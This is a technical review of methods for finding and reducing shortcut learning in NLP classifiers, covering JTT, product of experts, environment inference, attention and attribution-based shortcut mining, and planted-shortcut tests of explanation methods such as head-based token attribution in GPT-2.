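On MultiNLI, JTT closed about half of the gap to group DRO, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%. On CivilComments, it closed nearly all of the gap. Environment inference is a less independent check on CivilComments than it seems, because Creager and colleagues used a simplified second step to save computing time. That step ended up separating the reference model's errors from its correct answers, much as JTT does.

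The CivilComments result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a method can raise worst-group accuracy by correcting for a rare label without doing anything about a shortcut. *Just Train Twice* notes that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also lists class balancing among the methods that can improve accuracy across groups.

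### Keeping the shortcuts but spreading them out

*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) gives BERT several final layers, called experts, and a router that weights the experts for each input. During training, a penalty pushes the router to send different inputs to different experts. The aim is for the experts to come to depend on different cues, rather than to remove shortcuts during training.

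At test time, Honda and colleagues ignore the router, since its weights reflect cues that may no longer hold. One option is to average the experts. A more cautious option is to score each label by the lowest probability that any expert gives it, and choose the label with the highest score:

$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\;\min_{k}\;p^{k}(y\mid x),$$

where $p^k$ is the output of expert $k$. Suppose two experts go by word overlap and give entailment 0.90 and 0.85, while a third gives it 0.05. The average is 0.60, so averaging predicts entailment. Under the cautious rule, entailment scores 0.05 and non-entailment scores 0.10, so non-entailment wins. With only two labels, the rule amounts to following the most confident expert. It helps if that expert is depending on something better than a shortcut, which nothing guarantees.

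The method usually helped in their experiments. Accuracy on HANS rose from 55.2% for ordinary BERT to 67.2%. On PAWS, which tests whether two sentences with many words in common are paraphrases, it rose from 36.7% to 55.7%. But accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.0% on MNLI and from 91.5% to 83.8% on the ordinary paraphrase data, and the results varied a lot between runs. The method also raised the HANS accuracy of DeBERTa-v3-large, a stronger model about three times the size, from 66.3% to 74.4%.

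One could avoid this drawback by applying the cautious rule only when the inputs look unusual. Honda and colleagues suggest measuring how much the router's weights overlap between inputs, which requires no labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.02 on ordinary MNLI data and 0.63 on HANS. On fact-checking data, however, the difference was small and went in the opposite direction, so a user would not know in advance what change in overlap to look for.

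### Hard examples and wrong labels

A weak model's prediction may differ from the label because the example contradicts a shortcut, is difficult, or has the wrong label. If an annotator marked a plain contradiction as entailment, JTT will count the weak model's correct prediction of contradiction as an error and repeat the example many times.

On MultiNLI, the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, makes up only 2.2% of the error set that JTT collects, compared with 1.0% of the training data. So for every example from that group, JTT repeats about 44 others. The error set also misses a third of the group.

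*Just Train Twice* gives a partial reply. It replaced each example in the error set with a random one from the same group, which should remove most of the unusually hard or mislabelled examples. Worst-group accuracy barely changed (86.7% before, 86% after), so the gain seems to come from which groups the set over-represents, not from the difficulty of particular examples. But the test used the waterbird pictures, where the worst group makes up 19% of the error set. The result may not hold for MultiNLI, where the set is much noisier.

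The opposite mistake is to treat every easy example as a shortcut example. In *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, He, Deng and colleagues (2023) treat a first model's high confidence as the sign of a shortcut. When that model is more than 90% confident in an example, they move part of the example's label to an extra dummy class, which the final model ignores at test time. This raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.1% and lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.2%. They justify the method by noting that the first model is confident about a larger share of ordinary test examples than of examples built to defeat shortcuts, but this would also be true if the ordinary examples were just easier.

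Sanh and colleagues showed that this approach can fail badly when the weak model is too capable. They replaced TinyBERT with a 41-million-parameter model, which learned much more of the real task, so training pushed the main model away from correct answers as well as shortcuts. The main model then scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs, but 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing.

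### How confident the weak model should be

Product of experts divides out the weak model's predicted probabilities, so they have to be accurate. Suppose the legitimate evidence favours entailment with probability 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), and the shortcut cue also favours it, with a true probability of 0.7. Together they give odds of about 9.3 to 1. If the weak model outputs 0.7, dividing it out leaves the correct 4 to 1. If it outputs 0.95 (19 to 1), the main model is left with odds of about 0.5 to 1 and predicts non-entailment, against the legitimate evidence.

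Xiong and colleagues proved that, for tasks with two equally common labels, the main model's predictions get worse as the error in the weak model's probabilities grows past a threshold. They also found such errors in weak models already in use. They corrected them with calibration, an extra step that adjusts the weak model's probabilities to match how often it is right. With a weak model built using Utama and colleagues' method, calibration raised the main model's accuracy from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS and from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI.

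The gain on HANS is within the variation between runs, and calibration did not help one of the four training methods on HANS. But accuracy on MNLI improved too, so calibration seems worth the small effort. The result also counts against advice from Utama and colleagues, who deliberately made their weak model overconfident because they thought this helped it pick out shortcut examples.

### Group labels return in the tuning

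JTT needs no group labels for training, but someone has to choose when to stop the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. The JTT paper chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set with group labels. When it used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the waterbird pictures fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that ordinary training reached when tuned with group labels. Creager and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy to tune their method on CivilComments. In both cases somebody had to know the shortcut, although they needed labels for far fewer examples than training with group labels would require. For the waterbirds, 119 labelled validation pictures were enough.

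Not every method has this problem. Utama and colleagues chose their weak model without referring to any shortcut. It had to be about 60% to 70% accurate on training examples it hadn't seen, and more than 0.9 confident in over 90% of its predictions. Honda and colleagues tuned their own method using only ordinary validation data, and reran the older methods under the same restriction. On HANS, ordinary BERT scored 55.2%, JTT 57.3%, environment inference 61.5% and a version of Utama and colleagues' method 63.7%. On PAWS, none of the three methods beat ordinary BERT.

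Honda and colleagues conclude that the older methods help little without special tuning data. That understates how well Utama and colleagues' method did on HANS, where it gained 8.5 points without losing accuracy on MNLI. The mixture of experts gained 12 points on HANS but lost more than 3 on MNLI. However, Utama and colleagues' method lost almost 6 points on PAWS. Without test sets like HANS and PAWS, nobody could tell whether the method had helped or done harm.

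### What pooled data cannot settle

There is also a limit that tuning on ordinary data cannot remove. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) considers a label and two cues, each of which may or may not match the label. Both cues match it in 63.75% of examples, only the first in 11.25%, only the second in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Half the examples come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which example came from which environment.

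Two explanations fit these numbers exactly. In the first, the label depends on the first cue, which matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. The second cue is spurious and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second explanation, the label depends on the second cue, which matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. The first cue is spurious and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Pooling the environments averages the spurious cue to 85% in the first explanation and 75% in the second, so both explanations give the same match rates for the two cues.

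Lin and colleagues prove that this holds in general. They assume that the label comes from certain real features plus independent noise, and that the spurious features correlate with the label. The learner gets only inputs and their labels, pooled from several environments, and makes no further assumptions. For any such data, another process with different real features, including some of the spurious ones, would generate the same distribution. More data of the same kind can't help, because both processes would fit it equally well.

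They tested this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits. In one dataset the label depends on the digit's shape and colour is spurious, and in the other the roles are reversed. The test data break the spurious link:

| Method | Label depends on shape | Label depends on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning, true environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

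Environment inference did well on the first dataset because the reference model had learned the spurious colour. On the second, colour was the right feature, but the reference model learned it again, so the method trained the final model to avoid it. Creager and colleagues had seen a similar failure. When they made shape the more reliable cue in the training data, their reference model learned shape and the method stopped working.

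The theorem allows these methods to work, but only under an assumption that the data can't confirm. Methods based on a weak model assume that whatever is easiest to learn is spurious. This is roughly true of word overlap in MNLI but much less true of film reviews, where "delightful" is as easy to learn as "Spielberg". A weak sentiment classifier would learn both, so product of experts would discount both.

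Lin and colleagues' method learns the environments from side information, such as the date or place of each example. They show that this information must meet two conditions to be enough. Once the real features are known, it must add nothing about the label. For every spurious feature, it must also be possible to use the information to divide the data into groups in which the feature's link to the label differs. For film reviews, the year of publication might work if Spielberg's films were better received in some years than in others. The year would be useless if his name predicted a positive review equally well every year.

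A test of this method used photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the spurious cue. Ordinary training gave a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. Using one annotation other than gender, such as whether the person looks young, made no difference, but using seven raised the accuracy to 67.3%. Invariant learning with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

Another option is to make stronger assumptions. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves a similar impossibility result for graph data, and avoids it by assuming that the relative strengths of the real and spurious correlations are consistent across environments. A person who knows the task can also supply information missing from the pooled data, but they need a candidate cue to judge. A search can provide one, but a weak model's probabilities alone cannot.

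## Comparing a model's attention across review datasets

A search for candidate cues can also start from a trained model instead of the data. Wang and colleagues built an early method that does this for models that classify reviews as positive or negative. It finds the words that matter most to a model, compares them between two sets of reviews, and tests the suspicious ones by swapping in synonyms. The comparison is based on the idea that "delightful" should matter in reviews of anything, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

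### From attention to a list of suspects

BERT processes a text in layers, and each layer updates the representation of every token (a word or part of a word) using a weighted mix of information from all the tokens. These weights are called attention.

The classifier bases its answer on a special token at the start of the text, so Wang and colleagues use the weights that go into updating this token in the last layer. Suppose a word has weight $a$ in a review, and the model gives the two labels the probabilities $p_{\text{pos}}$ and $p_{\text{neg}}$. The word's score in that review is

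$$I=\begin{cases} a\,p_{\text{pos}} & \text{if } p_{\text{pos}}>p_{\text{neg}},\\ -a\,p_{\text{neg}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and its score for the dataset is the average over all its occurrences.

One of the words they test is "bread". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a weight of 0.10 in a kitchen review that the model calls positive with probability 0.9. Its score in that review is 0.09. In a second review, it has a weight of 0.05 and the model predicts negative with probability 0.8, so its score is −0.04. The average of the two scores is 0.025.

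As with PMI, a word that occurs only once can top the list, so Wang and colleagues lower the scores of rare words. Their published formula takes a logarithm that is undefined when a word's average score is negative, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide how to handle those words.

They then normalise the scores, since the typical size may differ between datasets, and subtract:

$$d_w=\tilde I_w^{\,A}-\tilde I_w^{\,B},$$

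where $\tilde I_w^{\,A}$ is the normalised score of word $w$ in dataset $A$. If "bread" scores 0.7 in kitchen reviews and 0.1 in electronics reviews, the difference of 0.6 makes it a strong suspect. A word like "delightful", with 0.90 and 0.85, drops down the list. Wang and colleagues compared Amazon's kitchen reviews with its electronics reviews, and the film reviews in a dataset called SST-2 with Yelp's reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

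The last step is a counterfactual edit, which replaces each suspected shortcut word with one of similar meaning, such as "loaf" for "bread", and measures whether accuracy drops. It is the only step that tests whether the model relies on the word. If a word genuinely expresses sentiment, its synonyms should express the same sentiment, so the swap should have little effect on accuracy. If the model has tied the positive label to the word "bread", the swap removes that cue and accuracy should drop.

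### How many suspects were shortcuts

Human annotators checked the top 50 words after each step. These are the numbers they confirmed as shortcuts:

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After swapping synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Yelp | 9 | 15 | 28 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 39 | 50 | 50 |

On SST-2, the comparison between datasets, the most original part of the method, added only one word, while the synonym step added 14. On the kitchen reviews, attention alone did well, and the comparison left nothing for the synonym step to improve.

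The annotators judged only whether a word determines the sentiment of a review, so their judgments are evidence of whether a cue is legitimate, not of whether the model relies on it. The counts also don't measure how many shortcuts the search missed.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, object that the method needs several datasets for the same task, which can be expensive to collect. They instead look at how training changes a word's nearest neighbours inside the model. In RoBERTa, the neighbours of "Spielberg" included "Goldberg" and "Zimmerman" before training on SST-2, and "exquisite" and "remarkable" afterwards. They take each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after training and measure how much the classifier's predictions differ between the two sets.

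Annotators confirmed 53% of the top 50 words that this method found on SST-2, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. But the confirmed words include "not" and "problem", which often affect whether a review is favourable. An annotator who sees "not" alone may reasonably say it has no sentiment, even though a classifier that ignored it would make bad mistakes. I therefore think the 21-point difference is only weak evidence that this method is better.

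### Masking the words

Once the shortcut words are known, the simplest remedy is to mask them so that the model can't use them. Wang and colleagues conclude that mitigating the shortcuts they found makes models more robust in several applications. In one of these, a fairness test on a classifier that predicts people's occupations, the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 5.48 points to 0.86. The gap narrowed because accuracy for women fell from 99.50% to 92.40%, while accuracy for men didn't rise. Some loss was to be expected if the high accuracy for women had come partly from gendered words, but the size of the gap alone doesn't show it.

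The method did poorly in an independent test. In *Predict the Future from the Past?*, Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) adapted it to 418,893 posts that users of StockTwits, a social network for investors, had written and marked as bullish or bearish. They compared months instead of kinds of review. Using the first 18 months, they picked the 250 words whose attention scores varied most from month to month, then masked these words in the following 18 months and trained new models.

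BERT's F1 score on the next month's posts fell from 78.1 to 75.9. The drop in F1 from one month to the next, which masking was supposed to reduce, grew slightly from 2.05 to 2.18 points. RoBERTa and FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, showed the same pattern.

Guo and colleagues left out the synonym step, so their work tests only the comparison. The test is still informative because the comparison distinguishes the method from an ordinary attention ranking. Sentiment in posts about Tesla tended to follow the company's share price, so the sentiment that "Tesla" signalled changed over time. A cue like that may fail in a year but still be useful next month, and masking it discards that information.

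A fixed list also treats a word the same way in every text. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) instead flags words separately for each example, based on how much they contribute to the model's output. With this approach, "not" could at least stay in the reviews where it matters.

### When the comparison misleads

Comparing the two datasets won't reveal a shortcut that works in both. If reviewers of kitchenware and electronics both tend to use exclamation marks when they are pleased, the marks will score highly in both datasets and look genuine. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) points out that ordinary test sets have the same problem.

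The reverse error is to flag a word that does convey sentiment but is used mainly in one domain. "Leaks" is a serious complaint about a kettle but rarely comes up with headphones, so it could be mistaken for a shortcut in kitchen reviews. The SST-2 results suggest that this error is common. After the comparison with Yelp, annotators rejected 48 of the top 50 suspects because they thought those words did determine sentiment. Film critics and restaurant customers presumably use different words to praise and complain.

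Choosing a second dataset to reduce one of these errors makes the other more likely. A dataset very similar to the first will share its shortcuts, while a very different one will make genuine words look like shortcuts. The user has to choose a dataset in between, and the method offers no way to tell whether the choice was good.

### When a synonym isn't a synonym

The synonym step is meant to keep words like "leaks" from being wrongly labeled as shortcuts, but it depends on finding good synonyms. Even "loaf" is a doubtful replacement for "bread". It would turn "bread machine" into "loaf machine" in a review, and that odd phrase might change a model's prediction even if the model hadn't relied on "bread".

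Research on adversarial attacks, which change words to fool a classifier, has examined the synonym sources that Wang and colleagues use, including WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 replacements that an attack had taken from WordNet and found that only 20% matched the sense in which the original text used the word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but changing "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it" makes no sense.

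The other source is word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that similar words lie close together. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word, Chiang and Lee found on average about one synonym, usually in the wrong sense. Requiring a minimum similarity still lets through many poor replacements. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, studied an attack with the same minimum as Wang and colleagues, a cosine similarity of 0.5. People judged that fewer than a quarter of its replacements preserved the meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found new grammatical errors in 38% of the altered texts.

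Attacks choose replacements because they fool the model, so these are probably worse than typical replacements from the same sources. But the count of 30 neighbours describes the source itself. Hauser and colleagues also found that the replacement words were much rarer in the training data than the originals, which is another reason a model might fail. A fairer test would compare the drop from replacing "bread" with the drop from replacing words that nobody suspects of being shortcuts, using equally rare and awkward replacements.

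The test can also miss a shortcut. If "film" and "movie" are both associated with positive reviews in the training data, swapping one for the other leaves the shortcut in place, so accuracy won't fall.

### Whether attention shows what matters

The search starts from attention weights, but researchers have long disputed whether these weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) showed that a model often makes essentially the same prediction when its attention weights are replaced with very different ones. This makes it hard to say that either set of weights shows which words produced the prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) argued in response that the original weights can still be an explanation even if alternatives exist. On some datasets, fixed weights did as well as learned ones, so results on those datasets could not resolve the dispute.

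More recent work mostly counts against using raw attention weights. *Contribution Weights* (2026) removed tokens from maths problems and measured how much this disturbed the model. Raw attention predicted this less well than a measure that also accounts for the information each token contributes, for every model and removal rate tested.

Attention weights also have no sign. A large weight shows that a model uses a token but not which label the token supports, as *Beyond Attention* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues take the sign from the prediction for the whole review. If a review praises the acting but the model correctly calls it negative, every word in it, including the praise, gets a negative score. Averaging over many reviews should reduce this error for common words.

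The main alternative is attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on sentiment classification. A method that combines attention across layers often highlighted punctuation and words like "the", while an attribution method called integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". The paper counts this in favour of integrated gradients because the result fits human intuition. That is a weak argument for shortcut mining, because a model may really be using the punctuation, and an explanation that shows only sensible words would hide the problem. A better check is to plant a shortcut and see which method finds it.

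### A shortcut degree for each example

In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to compare the model with the word statistics of its own training data, without a second dataset. They scored each training example, rather than each word, and called the score its shortcut degree.

Integrated gradients starts from a blank input $x_0$, here all zeros, and moves in $m$ small steps to the real input $x$. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each part of the input:

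$$g(x)=(x-x_0)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_y\big(x_0+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x_0)\big)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $f_y$ is the probability of the correct label, and Du and colleagues used 50 steps. The method gives each word a vector of scores, one for each number in the word's representation, and they used the length of that vector as the word's overall score. This discards the sign, so a word that counts against the label can rank as high as one that counts for it. They applied the method only to the layers on top of BERT. The inputs to those layers already mix information from the whole text, so a high score for one word may partly reflect other words.

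The word statistics use a version of PMI that multiplies the score by the word's frequency. The head of the distribution is the top 5% of words for each label, and it contains many negations, numbers, punctuation marks and other common words.

The shortcut degree combines two measurements:

- The first is 1 if either of the two most important words in the example is in the head, and 0 otherwise.
- The second is the cosine similarity between the importance scores early in training and at the end. It is 0 if the predicted label changed in between.

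They add the two and rescale the sum to between 0 and 1. The second measurement is based on the assumption that models learn shortcuts first, so it can wrongly flag easy examples as shortcut examples, as can the methods that use a weak model.

In MNLI, the most important word was in the head for 25.3% of training examples, and at least one of the top three was for 66.0%. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT prefers such words. But common words dominate both the head and ordinary text, so a word picked at random would often be in the head too. The percentages don't establish a preference without a comparison to randomly picked words.

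To reduce reliance, they first train a teacher model in the ordinary way and then soften its predictions on examples with a high shortcut degree $b$:

$$s_j=\frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}},$$

where $p_j$ is the teacher's probability for label $j$. If the teacher gives the three labels 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a shortcut degree of 0.9 turns them into about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. A second model then learns from a mixture of these softened predictions and the true labels, so it has less reason to be confident about the example.

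These are the accuracies for BERT, where the hard set contains the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong:

| Training | MNLI | MNLI hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 75.4% | 52.2% |
| Product of experts | 82.2% | 77.1% | 58.6% |
| Softened by shortcut degree | 84.4% | 77.1% | 58.0% |
| Softened by shuffled shortcut degrees | 84.2% | 73.7% | 55.3% |

The method gained about as much as product of experts without losing accuracy on MNLI. When Du and colleagues assigned the shortcut degrees to examples at random (last row), they still got more than half of the improvement on HANS. Much of that improvement therefore came from softening the predictions, not from finding the right examples to soften. On the hard set, shuffling the degrees made the model worse than ordinary training, so the shortcut degrees were informative there.

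They also planted a shortcut by adding an unusual quotation mark to 10% of the entailed training examples. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then predicted entailment for every test pair with the mark. After the remedy, it got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs right, up from none, but it still followed the mark most of the time.

### Counting every predictive word as a shortcut

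In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) used the first half of the shortcut degree, without the comparison between early and late training, to study calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They called a prediction shortcut-cued if any of its three most important words was in the head for the predicted label. Across five models and eight datasets, 51% to 97% of predictions met this definition. They concluded that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts.

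A well-calibrated model can plausibly rely on shortcuts, because a cue that works on the test data makes the model both confident and correct, but this measure is a poor way to show that. In "This is awesome!", it counts both the exclamation mark and "awesome" as shortcuts. On AG News, a news-topic dataset, it flags 92% to 97% of predictions, and Bihani and Rayz acknowledge that words like "President" and "Minister" can be genuine signs of world news. On a hate-speech dataset, it flags almost the same share (92% to 95%), even though the calibration error is 0.36 to 0.48, compared with 0.01 on AG News.

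Some of the flagged words may well be harmful. One model classified a story about American relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news, and Bihani and Rayz attribute the error to a shortcut. Removing "oil-rich" and rerunning the classifier would test that explanation.

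## Planted actor names as a test of explanation methods

Human annotators can confirm that a word like "bread" is a shortcut, but they can't count the shortcuts that a search missed. To plant a shortcut, researchers add a cue to the training data, train a model on that data, and check that the model relies on the cue. They then know what a search should find, so they can count its misses and false alarms.

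In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews. These names are much like Spielberg's as a cue, except that the researchers controlled how often each name appeared and with which label. They traced how a language model processed the names, then used what they learned to build a detection method.

### A good actor and a bad actor

The reviews came from IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment classification. Eshuijs and colleagues used software to find the actors' names, so that they could replace any name with another of the same gender. They also cut each review to two sentences. They then inserted the name of one "good" actor into positive training reviews and the name of one "bad" actor into negative ones. In one version, these were Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. The planted names appeared in only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training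 reviews.

The classifier was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned to answer "A" for negative or "B" for positive. The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor. These are the accuracies, averaged over four pairs of actors:

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
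| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the damage by averaging the two drops that a misleading name causes:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(84.09-54.30)+(69.91-33.43)\big]\approx 33.1\text{ points}.$$

When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. At 0.1%, accuracy on negative reviews with the good actor fell by about 15 points for two of the four actor pairs and by less than one point for the other two.

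The name doesn't have to match the label every time either. At a frequency of 0.1%, a name that went with its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points on average. A word count could easily miss this cue. At that frequency, a name appears in about 24 reviews. If all 24 have the same label, the z-test of Gardner and colleagues gives a score of 4.9, just above the threshold of about 4.7 for 20,000 words, but if only 80% do, the score is about 2.9. Four points is a small effect given how much the pairs differed, but it suggests that examining the model can add to what counting finds.

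### Tracing the name with path patching

Swapping the names shows that GPT-2 uses them, but not how. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which copy information between tokens using their own attention weights. Each layer also has an MLP, which transforms every token's representation separately. All these components add their outputs to a running total, and the total at the last token determines the answer. One can therefore measure how far each component pushes the answer towards "A" or "B" by calculating its logit difference, which is the amount it adds to the score for "A" minus the amount it adds to the score for "B".

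Path patching finds the components that carry a particular effect:

1. Run the model on a positive review with the bad actor's name.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and length, and store every component's output.
3. Run the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one. Let the replacement act only along a chosen path, such as the direct path to the answer.
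4. Measure how much the final logit difference changes, then repeat for the other components.

If replacing a head's output removes much of the push towards "negative", that head carried information about the name. Restricting the path separates a component's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other components.

Eshuijs and colleagues did this with 200 reviews. A few heads in the last two layers accounted for most of the direct effect, above all head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting from zero), followed by 10.10 and 10.6. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names. A second round of patching, along paths through these heads, mainly identified the MLP in the first layer. The likely explanation is that the early MLP adds learned associations to the name, and the late heads use them to push the answer towards a label.

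In GPT-2, a token's representation can depend only on the text up to that token. What the heads read at the name therefore can't reflect anything later in the review, which is why Eshuijs and colleagues describe the shortcut as a premature decision.

To check the circuit, they ran the model on reviews with a random name but replaced the circuit's activations with those the bad actor's name had produced. Accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with a random name, 63.5% with the bad actor's name, and 72.1% with a random name and the replaced activations. The circuit reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. The rest of the effect must come from other parts of the model. When the planted names were rarer in the training data, more components took part and the circuit was harder to isolate.

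### Head-based Token Attribution

Path patching requires a known shortcut, because someone has to choose which name to replace. Head-based Token Attribution (HTA) doesn't. It scores every token in a text in three steps:

1. Calculate each head's logit difference at the last token, and keep the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads for which it is large in either direction.
2. For each of these heads and each token $i$, calculate the logit difference the head would produce if it copied information only from that token.
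3. Multiply this by the attention the head actually gives the token, and add up the results over the heads.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{HTA}(i)=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{\,l-1}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\big),$$

where $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives token $i$ from the last token $T$. The vector $x_i^{\,l-1}$ is the token's representation from the previous layer, the matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$ turns it into what the head would copy, and LD is the logit difference.

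Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head gives "Sandler" an attention weight of 0.5 and would push the answer by +4, towards "negative", if it copied only from that token. The score is the product of the two, +2. If "brilliant" has a weight of 0.02 and a push of −3, its score is only −0.06. Unlike the attention weights that Wang and colleagues used, the score shows which label a token supports.

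Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with integrated gradients and with LIME, which masks random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. They took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the bad actor's name or a random name, and checked how well each method's scores separated the two. HTA and LIME ranked the bad actor's name above the random names about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

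However, this task is easier than shortcut mining. The researchers knew where the name was and checked only whether its score was higher for a planted name than for a random one. They did not test whether someone reading the highest-scoring words in ordinary reviews would pick out the actor. HTA also gives high scores to real sentiment words such as "good", so a person would still have to separate those from the shortcuts.

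On reviews without planted names, HTA gave a high score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", which the other two methods mostly ignored. In another review, HTA gave its highest score to the end of "Tarantino". This may be a natural shortcut much like Spielberg's name, but nobody swapped the name to test this. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop. HTA could give that full stop a high score even though the model had processed the sentence properly.

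### Switching off the heads

The heads that HTA selects also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. Eshuijs and colleagues switched them off in one model and got these accuracies, with the change in points in brackets:

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.4% (−8.3) | 82.2% (−0.3) | 81.4% (+18.5) |
| Negative | 61.8% (+30.2) | 73.1% (+0.6) | 74.8% (−13.9) |

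The average accuracy loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original actors hardly changed. The bad actor's name lost nearly all its effect on positive reviews, but the good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

This worked because the selected heads dealt mostly with names. In a model without such a strong shortcut, the heads with the largest logit differences might carry information about real sentiment, and switching them off could do harm. So someone has to check what the heads respond to before switching them off.

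### The best method depends on the model and the shortcut

Eshuijs and colleagues did not compare HTA with the method that had done best on BERT in an earlier test. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They used three types of shortcut:

- Single token: one token gives away the label.
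- Token in context: the token gives away the label only if a second special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens appear together, and their order gives away the label.

The models trained with the shortcut did use the planted tokens. On test texts where only the planted rule determined the label, they scored at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

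Each attribution method then ranked the tokens in every text. For the film reviews in SST-2, the table shows how many of the top-ranked tokens were planted, counting the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order |
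|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 50% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 58% | 31% | 100% | 76% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 58% | 71% | 100% | 87% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 88% | 77% | 100% | 84% | 85% |

A token's gradient is a vector that measures how sensitive the output is to each number in the token's representation, and "gradient length" is the length of this vector. On BERT, gradient length was the best method, or within a point of the best, for every dataset and type of shortcut. On the LSTM, it found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts, and the best method changed with the type of shortcut. A method that finds single words perfectly may therefore do badly on a slightly more complex cue.

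Small settings also mattered. Averaging the sensitivities instead of taking their length cut the result for BERT on SST-2 from almost 100% to between 41% and 45%. Integrated gradients depended heavily on the choice of blank input. The method highlights sensible words like "wonderful", but on BERT it often failed to give the top rank to the token that determined the answer. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

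### Shortcuts the user doesn't suspect

In all these tests, the researchers knew the shortcut and used texts that contained it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help a user who has no particular shortcut in mind. Their experiments used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs rather than text. They tied a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if it then put more than 85% of those images in the class tied to the cue.

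Attribution maps highlighted the tag on images that had it, but they also tended to do so for models that didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove reliance. A user who doesn't know about the tag may also examine only images without it, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps give no reliable warning in that case. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

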